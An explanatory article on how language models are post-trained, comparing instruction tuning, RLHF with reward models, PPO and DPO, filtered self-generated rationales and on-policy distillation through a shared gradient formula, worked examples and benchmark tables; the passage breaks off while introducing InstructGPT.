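# Human feedback, instruction tuning, self-generated rationales and on-policy distillation as ways to train a language model

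## What a training signal is

Post-training is the stage of building a large language model after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, and picks up language, facts and some ability to reason. Post-training turns this general predictor into a system that follows instructions or works through problems reliably. One method, instruction tuning, trains the model on written examples of good responses. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains it towards the kind of answer people preferred when they compared its outputs. A model can also train on its own written reasoning, after a filter has discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer. In on-policy distillation, a second model, usually a stronger one, scores every piece of text that the first model writes.

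These methods all adjust the model's parameters with nearly the same arithmetic. They differ in the training signal, meaning which text the update uses and how much weight it gives each part.

### Tokens, rollouts and rationales

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The probability of token t in a response y is written π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model, with parameters θ. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. A complete response sampled this way is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum with one term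 per token. This means a score for the whole response can be used to adjust the probability of each token in it.

A model that has only been pretrained may answer the problem "3 boxes of 12 pencils, 7 given away, how many are left?" or continue with another exercise, since textbooks contain both. The student, the usual name for the model in training, might write "3×12=36, 36−7=28, answer 28", but the right answer is 29. The steps before the final answer are called a rationale. In this one, the multiplication is correct but the subtraction is wrong, and the final answer repeats the error.

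Rationales matter because they let models do far more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers and add them. DeepSeek-V3 could chain only a few such steps when it answered directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could chain more than 100.

### One update, different weights

Training moves θ in small steps. In all four methods, a step on one response has the form

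Δθ ∝ Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

The gradient ∇ log π(…) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of token yₜ fastest. The weight wₜ is a number. A positive weight makes the token more likely in that context, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a token with weight zero contributes nothing. *DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024) calls this number the gradient coefficient and uses it to compare supervised fine-tuning, filtered sampling and several reinforcement learning algorithms. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo et al., 2025) gives much the same formula and adds two factors that practical algorithms need: a mask that switches off updates likely to destabilise training, and a correction for text that an older version of the model wrote.

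Tokens with equal weights can still receive updates of different sizes. The model converts its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, and the gradient of log π with respect to the chosen token's logit is 1 minus that token's probability. The push on the logit is therefore 90 times as large for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.99, which hardly moves. Negative weights are also less informative than positive ones. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that pushing one token down raises the logit of every other token in proportion to the probability it already has. If an update marks 28 as wrong after "36−7=", the student shifts towards other answers to which it already gave some probability, which may be the correct 29 or another wrong answer such as 27.

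The formula doesn't specify who wrote the tokens or where the weights come from. Training is on-policy when the current student wrote the text, and off-policy otherwise. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; here each token is an action.) Under Song and Zheng's strict use of the term, a response the student wrote many updates ago no longer counts as on-policy, even if a teacher gives it new scores.

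| Method | Who wrote the tokens | Weight wₜ |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (instruction tuning) | A person or another model | 1 on every token |
| Human feedback (RLHF) | The student | One advantage for the whole response, the same on every token |
| Filtered rationales | The student | 1 on every token if the final answer is right, 0 if it is wrong |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A separate weight for each token, from a teacher's probabilities |

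With demonstrations, the student would train on someone else's correct solution to the pencil problem, so its own mistake would never enter the training. Under RLHF, the faulty rollout would probably receive a negative weight, which would make all of it less likely, including the correct "3×12=36". The answer filter would discard the rollout. Only a distillation teacher can treat the multiplication and the subtraction differently. Supervision density is the number of separate judgements a signal provides per rollout. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, classes demonstrations as dense too, because each of their tokens is a separate target.

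The table's rows on RLHF and filtered rationales are simplified. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, trains an additional model to estimate the value of each partial response, which gives every token a different advantage. The human judgement still applies to the whole response. RLHF also usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) defines the weight as the reward minus this penalty. The best-known procedure for filtered rationales samples them from the previous round's model, so they are only loosely on-policy.

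### The policy gradient and the advantage

The weight in the RLHF row comes from a result known as the policy gradient. Let R(y) be the reward for response y, and let J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y) be the average reward that the student earns on prompt x. The reward may be a program's verdict on a finished text, which offers no gradient to follow. But R does not depend on θ, so only π needs differentiating, and since ∇π = π ∇ log π,

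∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) R(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

The right-hand side is an average over the student's own rollouts. A trainer can estimate it by sampling a few rollouts, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this gives the common update with wₜ = R(y) at every position.

With few samples this estimate is noisy. To reduce the noise, trainers subtract a baseline, an estimate of the student's average reward on the prompt, from each response's reward. The result is called the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. Suppose the student attempts the pencil problem eight times and reaches the right answer, 29, twice,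 with reward 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. This mean includes the rollout's own reward; averaging over only the other seven would satisfy Lambert's condition exactly. GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43, giving advantages of about 1.73 and −0.58.

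Training only on rollouts that reach the right answer gives the same gradient without a baseline. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced self-taught rationales, writes this filter as a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong rollout therefore adds nothing to the gradient, instead of counting against the student.

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the source of the training text and how that text is weighted both matter. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on mathematics in several ways. Training on filtered samples from the current student gave much better final results than training on filtered samples from the initial model, although the two performed about equally early on, when the student had changed little. GRPO did better still. The researchers credit its graded and negative weights, but the comparison does not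 cleanly isolate their effect, because GRPO took its scores from a trained reward model while the filter checked answers directly.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

In on-policy distillation the weights come from comparing two sets of next-token probabilities, the student's π and the teacher's q. The standard measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on the direction in which one takes it:

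Forward KL = Σₐ q(a) log [q(a) / π(a)]

Reverse KL = Σₐ π(a) log [π(a) / q(a)]

Both sums run over the possible next tokens a. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL over the student's. Take a case with only two possible tokens, where the teacher has (0.5, 0.5) and the student (0.9, 0.1). With natural logarithms, which give a result in nats:

Forward: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

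Reverse: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The large term in the forward sum comes from the token the student underuses, and the large term in the reverse sum comes from the token it overuses. The gap between the two sums widens as the student grows more one-sided. With the student at (0.99, 0.01), forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL only to 0.64. If the student gave the underused token zero probability, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would be 0.69. Forward KL is therefore high when the student leaves out what the teacher might write, while reverse KL is high when the student writes what the teacher would not. For example, with the teacher at (0.99, 0.01) and the student at (0.5, 0.5), reverse KL is 1.61 and forward KL is 0.64.

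When a student is too small to copy its teacher exactly, the direction of the KL divergence affects how it approximates the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates this by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve across every peak, which also puts probability where the target has little, while minimizing reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and leaves the others uncovered.

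Both directions of KL fit the common update. Forward KL depends on the student only through the term −Σ q(a) log π(a), so minimising it means drawing tokens from the teacher and raising the student's log-probability of them with weight 1. This is the row for demonstrations, where the demonstrator is an implicit teacher whose probabilities nobody can inspect. For reverse KL, the student draws the token and the weight is log q(a) − log π(a). In the two-token case, the overused token gets a weight of −0.59 and the neglected one gets +1.61. The student draws the overused token nine times in ten and the neglected one once in ten, so the average weight is −0.37, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

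Derivations that start from whole sequences pair reverse KL with text written by the student and forward KL with text written by the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, argue that a trainer can choose the divergence and the source of the text separately, because either divergence can be computed at any position in any text if the teacher's probabilities are available. They distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, using all four combinations. Forward KL raised the student's entropy, the spread of its next-token probabilities, and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model had written the text. The source of the text had an effect two to three times smaller. They also note that the choice of divergence stops mattering once the student and teacher nearly agree, because the two gradients then coincide.

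Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, also consider an idealised case in which the teacher is the student itself with its right answers made more probable by a fixed factor. They prove that, for a single prompt and a right-or-wrong reward, the policy gradient, fine-tuning on this teacher's text and distillation on the student's text all point in the same direction. Real demonstrators and teachers are not like this, so the choice of method matters.

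### Exposure bias

A student model trained only on other people's text learns to continue from correct beginnings. When it generates, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. For example, no demonstration of the pencil problem contains the error "36−7=28", so none shows what to write after it.

The classic estimate of how errors compound comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert's actions in a game or a vehicle. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates Ross and Bagnell's earlier proof that a learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters can incur an extra loss of up to εT² over T steps. At each step the learner has about an ε chance of erring, and one error can lead to errors at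 every later step. The paper also cites a sequence-prediction example that comes close to this worst case. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the learner makes 0.1 mistakes on average if someone keeps correcting its history, and about 4.7 if nobody does, according to the formula for that example.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), changes where the expert's advice applies:

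1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it creates itself, the extra cost falls to at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. The gain depends on u being small, as it is when the expert can read "36−7=28" and correct it on the next line. If a mistake can't be corrected, u can grow with T, and the extra cost can again be quadratic in T. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models, with a teacher model in place of the expert.

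How well the quadratic bound describes language models is debatable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study conditions closer to language modelling. They show that the error from plain imitation of a deterministic expert grows only linearly with length if the learner is trained with the logarithmic loss of supervised fine-tuning and uses the same parameters at every step. But people and teacher models do not write deterministically, and error can again grow quadratically when the expert varies its actions. The analysis also mostly assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly, which a small student of a large teacher often cannot do.

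Measurements show that a language model's errors in earlier turns of a conversation make errors in later turns more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a word list with a number for each word and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, became less accurate after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way, or that the models may work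 out each turn afresh, since their reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers.

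## Instruction tuning from written demonstrations

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains a pretrained model on prompts paired with good responses. It uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining but much less data. It usually comes first in post-training, because methods that train a model on its own responses need a model that already writes sensible ones.

Google's FLAN (2021) rewrote about 60 existing language datasets as instructions, and training a model on them improved its performance on kinds of tasks it had not been trained on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people to write demonstrations and trained the model on them before RLHF. Self-Instruct (2022) needed only 175 human-written tasks, from which GPT-3 generated about 52,000 instructions with responses. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) is a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, tuned on a similar set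 generated by a stronger OpenAI model. LIMA (2023) tuned a larger LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples and argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that cover the tasks the student should handle, and remove any that overlap with the tests.
2. Obtain a response to each prompt from a person or a teacher model, and discard those that are incomplete or repetitive.
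3. Format each conversation with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking and where a response ends.
4. Exclude the prompt tokens from the loss.
5. Minimize the cross-entropy of the remaining tokens.
6. Stop before the student starts to memorize the examples.

Let z be the formatted conversation, and let mₜ be 1 for response tokens and 0 for all others. With N response tokens, the loss is

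L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ mₜ log π(zₜ | z₁…zₜ₋₁)

The factor mₜ is the loss mask. The student still reads the prompt as context but isn't trained to predict it, because its job is to answer users' questions rather than write them. The end marker counts as part of the response so that the student learns to stop. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a typical setup, with 200,000 conversations packed end to end into 31,402 sequences of 8,192 tokens and loss only on the assistant's responses.

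For the pencil problem, the demonstration might read "3×12=36, 36−7=29, answer 29". Suppose that after "36−7=" the student gives 28 a probability of 0.6 and 29 a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, compared with 0.05 for a token the student predicts with probability 0.95. The update raises the logit of 29 in proportion to 0.8 and lowers the logit of 28 in proportion to 0.6. The student's old error becomes less likely only as a by-product of learning the right token. A student that subtracts well but multiplies badly would receive the same demonstration.

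Some recipes use errors indirectly to build training data. In *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), a teacher fixes incorrect responses, and the corrected versions become training targets. This focuses the data on known weak points, but the student still trains on the teacher's text.

The right number of passes over the data, or epochs, depends on its size. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used 13 epochs for fewer than 1,000 examples and five for more than 3,160. *Turing LLM Post-Training* reports about one epoch over 5.27 million examples. For sets above 31,600 examples, Guha and colleagues used a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁵, as did *WildTrace* (2026) for two epochs on a 7-billion-parameter model. A rising loss on held-out demonstrations is a warning sign of memorization, but that loss only measures how well the student predicts the demonstrator's wording. Ettinger, Bertsch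 and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, therefore picked their checkpoints by benchmark scores and by reading answers to test questions.

Formatting details seem to matter less, as long as the format is the same in training and use. Guha and colleagues found roughly equal results with two chat templates, and no consistent effect from packing.

### Who writes the responses

Teacher models now write most of the responses in open recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an eight-stage recipe built on public datasets, commissioned no new human annotation. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated responses with two openly available reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the version that answers directly, they replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1. Because such text carries the teacher's habits, they also filtered out responses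 that mentioned other developers.

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues tested this by tuning the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different sets of 31,600 examples. The student averaged 71.6 on mathematics benchmarks when QwQ-32B had answered the mathematics questions it was tuned on, and 64.8 when DeepSeek-R1 had. Yet DeepSeek-R1 beats QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams. The experiment does not explain why. Song and Zheng point to scaling studies of distillation during pretraining, in which a better teacher helps a student of fixed size and budget up to a point and then starts to hurt it. Testing teachers on a small sample is a cheap precaution before paying for answers to a million prompts.

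Checking the teacher's answers before training on them has helped surprisingly little. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 responses to mathematics questions. Training on all of them gave an average score of 41.9, training on a random half gave 41.6, and training on a half verified by a GPT model gave 40.0. On an earlier dataset, verification lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1 to 64.5. The effect may be weak partly because filtering removes hard questions along with wrong answers, and a long solution with a wrong ending can still contain many sound steps. The case for filtering is clearer where a program can check the response exactly. In their data for precise instruction following, Ettinger and colleagues kept only responses that met the stated constraints.

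### Breadth, number and quality

How broad the training data should be depends on what the student is for, and a general assistant needs examples of every skill its developers want to keep. Ettinger and colleagues started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. In the mix for the direct-answer model, mathematics data raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 6.6 to 14.2, but lowered the score on IFEval, a test of explicit formatting instructions, from 61.7 to 54.0. Instruction-following data raised IFEval to 74.1 but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Even the old FLAN data helped, raising the score on a suite of varied reasoning tasks from 29.5 to 35.0. Because every addition also enlarged the dataset, the gains do not come from the category alone. The losses are better evidence of the category's effect, since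 they appeared despite the extra data.

When a student model only needs to reason well, drawing its training questions from more sources can lower its scores. Guha and colleagues took the same number of coding questions from the best two, four, eight or 16 sources, and the average score fell steadily from 41.3 to 36.4 as the number of sources rose. Selecting difficult questions, or questions that drew long answers from a model, beat random selection by 4 to 6 points. Having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times worked about as well as collecting more questions and made the dataset much easier to enlarge. Model-written questions worked as well as human-written ones. In mathematics, the best synthetic source scored 58.8 and the best human-written source 58.5.

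LIMA's result suggests that a thousand good examples can be enough to teach a model the form of a helpful answer. Difficult reasoning benefits from many more, even when the examples are carefully selected. Guha and colleagues compared their data with s1.1 and LIMO, two hand-curated sets of around 1,000 reasoning problems. Models trained on their data did better with a similar number of examples, and scores on many benchmarks kept rising up to a million examples.

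The share of each skill in a mix also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. In *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), the training mix for a very small model has 3.16 million examples. Instruction-following examples make up 2.8% of the examples but only 1.3% of the tokens, because they are short. When every token has equal weight, longer responses dominate the loss.

### A current recipe, stage by stage

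Most open recipes are based on Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It starts with instruction tuning, continues with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and ends with reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that all three stages transferred easily to a different family of models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) puts the demonstration set for that family at about 939,000 prompts. Olmo 3 uses about 2.27 million examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 2.15 million for the direct-answer models.

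Ettinger and colleagues published scores after every stage, and the table shows those for the 32-billion-parameter models. "Think" models reason at length before answering, while "Instruct" models answer directly. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In AlpacaEval, another language model judges which of two responses is better.

| Benchmark | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Think, final | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, final |
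|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 80.6 | 12.7 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Demonstrations with full reasoning give the Think model most of its final mathematics scores. The Instruct model gets most of its AIME score from later stages, even though its training starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Its score after instruction tuning is low, probably because training on short answers taught it to skip the working that hard problems need. Starting from the Think checkpoint still helped a 7-billion-parameter version, raising its average after instruction tuning from 44.5 to 47.8, and its answers stayed short.

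In the same project, Ettinger and colleagues found that further tuning the Think model on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B lowered its performance. They then paired responses from Qwen3 32B with much worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and training the Think model with DPO to prefer the better response in each pair improved its performance. Qwen3 32B's responses were no longer useful to imitate, but the Think model could still learn from how they differed from poor ones.

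### Scaling up teacher-written reasoning

The experiments by Guha and colleagues produced OpenThoughts3, a dataset of 1.2 million examples (850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science) with reasoning written by QwQ-32B. Thinking Machines used 400,000 of its prompts to train Qwen3-8B-Base, which then solved 60% of AIME 2024. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Extending that line gives 70% at about 2 million prompts, a gain of a little over four points each time the data doubles.

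The extrapolation fits Guha and colleagues' results reasonably well. It predicts about 67% on AIME 2024, and their student, an older Qwen model, scored 69.0% after training on all 1.2 million examples. The two runs used different students and training settings, so the agreement may be partly luck. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, and Guha and colleagues had used it to choose their recipe. On AIME 2025, which they had held back, the score rose from 8.0% before training to 53.3%. The benefit of more data also varied by test. Scores on two easier mathematics tests were close to saturation at the largest dataset size, and scores on a set of expert-level questions across many subjects hardly improved with more data.

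The length of the demonstrations matters too. In a test with 12,000 examples, Guha and colleagues removed the passages where the teacher expresses doubt and rechecks its work, which cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 330. The student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. When they instead kept only examples with traces of up to 8,192 tokens, the score fell from 51.4 to 42.3, though part of that drop may come from having fewer examples.

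### Style without accuracy

The best-known failure of instruction tuning is a student that sounds like its teacher and knows no more than before. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly ones that users had shared online. Crowdworkers compared the results with ChatGPT's own answers and rated about 70% of them as equal or better. On factual questions the picture was very different:

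| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT-written factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

These are scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. ChatGPT itself scored 31. Broad imitation lowered the students' scores. Format may explain some of the drop, since the benchmark requires an exact match and the students had learned to answer conversationally. But their scores on tests of general knowledge and coding did not improve either.

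The students did become more like ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained student 81%, about as often as ChatGPT itself when sampled a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms. Like ChatGPT, the student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong.

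The loss function helps to explain this. Headings, lists and confident phrasing recur in thousands of examples, so every batch reinforces them, while a particular fact may appear only once. Gudibande and colleagues also endorse, but did not test, the suggestion that training a student model on facts it hasn't already learned may teach it to guess, because those demonstrations are confident statements with no basis in what it has learned.

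When this failure occurs, preference scores rise while scores on questions with a definite answer stay flat. Much newer data for Olmo 3 show the same pattern. When Ettinger and colleagues added real user conversations to their base mix, the AlpacaEval score rose from 5.8 to 19.2, while MMLU moved from 50.0 to 51.9 and GPQA fell from 25.2 to 23.7. GPT-4 was no more reliable a judge than the crowdworkers in the 2023 study. Evaluating an instruction-tuned model therefore requires tests with checkable answers in the domains that matter, or raters who know the subject.

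Later work has narrowed the conclusion. The OpenThoughts3 results show that imitation can transfer ability in mathematics and code, though under different conditions. The demonstrations spelled out the procedure as well as the answer, and they concentrated on a few domains. There were also far more of them. The 1.2 million examples averaged some 11,600 tokens each, for a total of around 14 billion tokens, about 90 times the largest set in the 2023 study. Gudibande and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that only a very large amount of imitation data or a better base model could close the gap. Their success with 6,000 narrow factual examples also suggested that imitation can work on a narrow task. The warning still holds for a small, broad set of conversations, especially if the student lacks the underlying knowledge.

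### Reweighting the loss

Standard instruction tuning gives every response token a weight of 1, and several researchers have asked whether other weights would improve generalization. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the fine-tuning update as a policy gradient averaged over the student's own rollouts, which requires dividing by the probability that the student gives the demonstrated text. In this view, instruction tuning is reinforcement learning with a very large reward for demonstrated text that the student would rarely write, which can make training unstable and encourage memorization.

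Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the student's probability p for that token and treats this factor as a constant in the gradient. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, training now maximizes each token's probability instead of its logarithm. The size of the gradient on the token's logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For the correct 29 in the pencil problem, with p = 0.2, it falls from 0.8 to 0.16, and for a token with p = 0.01 it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. Training thus concentrates on tokens to which the student already gives a reasonable probability. Wu and colleagues report better results than with the standard loss on several mathematics benchmarks.

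The drawback, by the same arithmetic, is that a student can hardly learn anything to which it currently assigns a very low probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested a family of such losses in *Beyond Log Likelihood* and found that the best choice depends on the base model's existing knowledge. Losses that give less weight to improbable tokens did better where the model was strong, as in mathematics, and ordinary cross-entropy did better where it had little relevant knowledge. In between, neither had a consistent advantage.

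## Reinforcement learning from human comparisons

Recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, so people in RLHF only compare answers that the student has written. A second model learns to predict their choices.

### The procedure

1. Start from an instruction-tuned student and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model.
2. Sample several responses from the student for each prompt.
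3. Have people rank the responses to each prompt from best to worst.
4. Train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, to reproduce the rankings.
5. Let the student answer new prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and update it towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model.
6. If the budget allows, collect rankings of the updated student's responses and repeat from step 4.

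The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. People work only in step 3. The reward model replaces them in step 5, which makes it practical to score hundreds of thousands of responses.

### Turning rankings into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

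P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. If a labeler preferred y_w to y_l, the loss on that pair is

L = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

When the reward model scores y_w higher by 1, the loss is 0.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores further apart with a strength of 0.27. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.31, and the gradient would push the scores toward each other with a strength of 0.73.

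The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing. It also assumes that each response has a single level of quality that people agree on, apart from random noise. If half the labelers want short answers and half want long ones, the reward model learns a compromise that may suit neither group.

A comparison contains very little about why one response is better. Suppose a labeler sees two answers to the pencil problem:

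- A: "29 pencils are left."
- B: "3×12=36, 36−7=28, so 28 pencils are left."

The labeler prefers A because B is wrong. The training record contains only the prompt, the two texts and the choice. It doesn't mark the subtraction as the error or the multiplication as correct, and it would look the same if the labeler liked short answers. From this pair alone, the reward model could just as well learn to penalize written working. Other comparisons have to rule that out, and they can't if a superficial feature usually accompanies the better answer.

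### Maximizing the score without drifting too far

The student, π, now trains to maximize

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the student writes y and π_ref is the reference model. This is the reverse KL divergence. The penalty keeps the student close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the student from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

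π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the result by solving this equation for r and substituting it into the objective, which becomes J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

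The coefficient β sets how much a difference in score can change what the student writes. Suppose the reference model writes a particular wrong solution to the pencil problem three times as often as a particular right one, and the reward model scores the right one 1 higher. With β = 1, the optimal student writes the right solution 0.9 times as often as the wrong one. With β = 0.5 it writes the right one 2.5 times as often, and with β = 0.1 about 7,300 times as often. If the reward model mistakenly scored the wrong solution 1 higher, a small β would push the student just as strongly towards the wrong solution.

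Nobody can compute Z(x), because the sum runs over every possible text, so a trainer has to approach the optimum by sampling. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). Each token of a rollout receives a small reward or penalty, −β log(π/π_ref), for its share of the drift, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The baseline for each token's advantage is a value model's prediction of the reward still to come. PPO then maximizes, for each token,

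min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student wrote the rollout. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving updates once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. The limit prevents one batch of rollouts from changing the student too much.

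### Direct preference optimization

PPO needs four models at once: the student, the reference, the reward model and the value model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the last two. They took the logarithm of the formula for the optimum and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Putting the student in the place of π* gives a loss that a trainer can compute directly from the comparisons:

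L = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

The student's log-probabilities relative to the reference model's now serve as the reward model. In the common update, every token of the preferred response gets the weight β(1 − p) and every token of the rejected one gets −β(1 − p), where p is the probability that the current student's implicit rewards give to the human choice. At the start p is 0.5, and the weights shrink as the student learns to rank the pair correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the factor (1 − p), the student could degenerate.

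In the pencil problem, DPO's effect depends on how the two responses overlap. If both begin "3×12=36, 36−7=" and then one gives 29 and the other 28, the updates on the shared beginning cancel exactly, and the pair works almost like a correction of the subtraction. Answers A and B above don't share a beginning, so DPO makes all of B less likely, including the correct multiplication.

DPO is simpler to run than PPO, and in the original paper's tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters it did at least as well. However, because its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, the probability of the preferred response can fall as long as that of the rejected one falls further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this problem, called likelihood displacement, among DPO's known failures. The original version also trains on a fixed set of pairs, which becomes off-policy as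 soon as the student changes. Online DPO samples new pairs from the current student and has a reward model or judge choose between them, but it loses some of the original's simplicity.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the full procedure to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well they agreed with the researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of the model.

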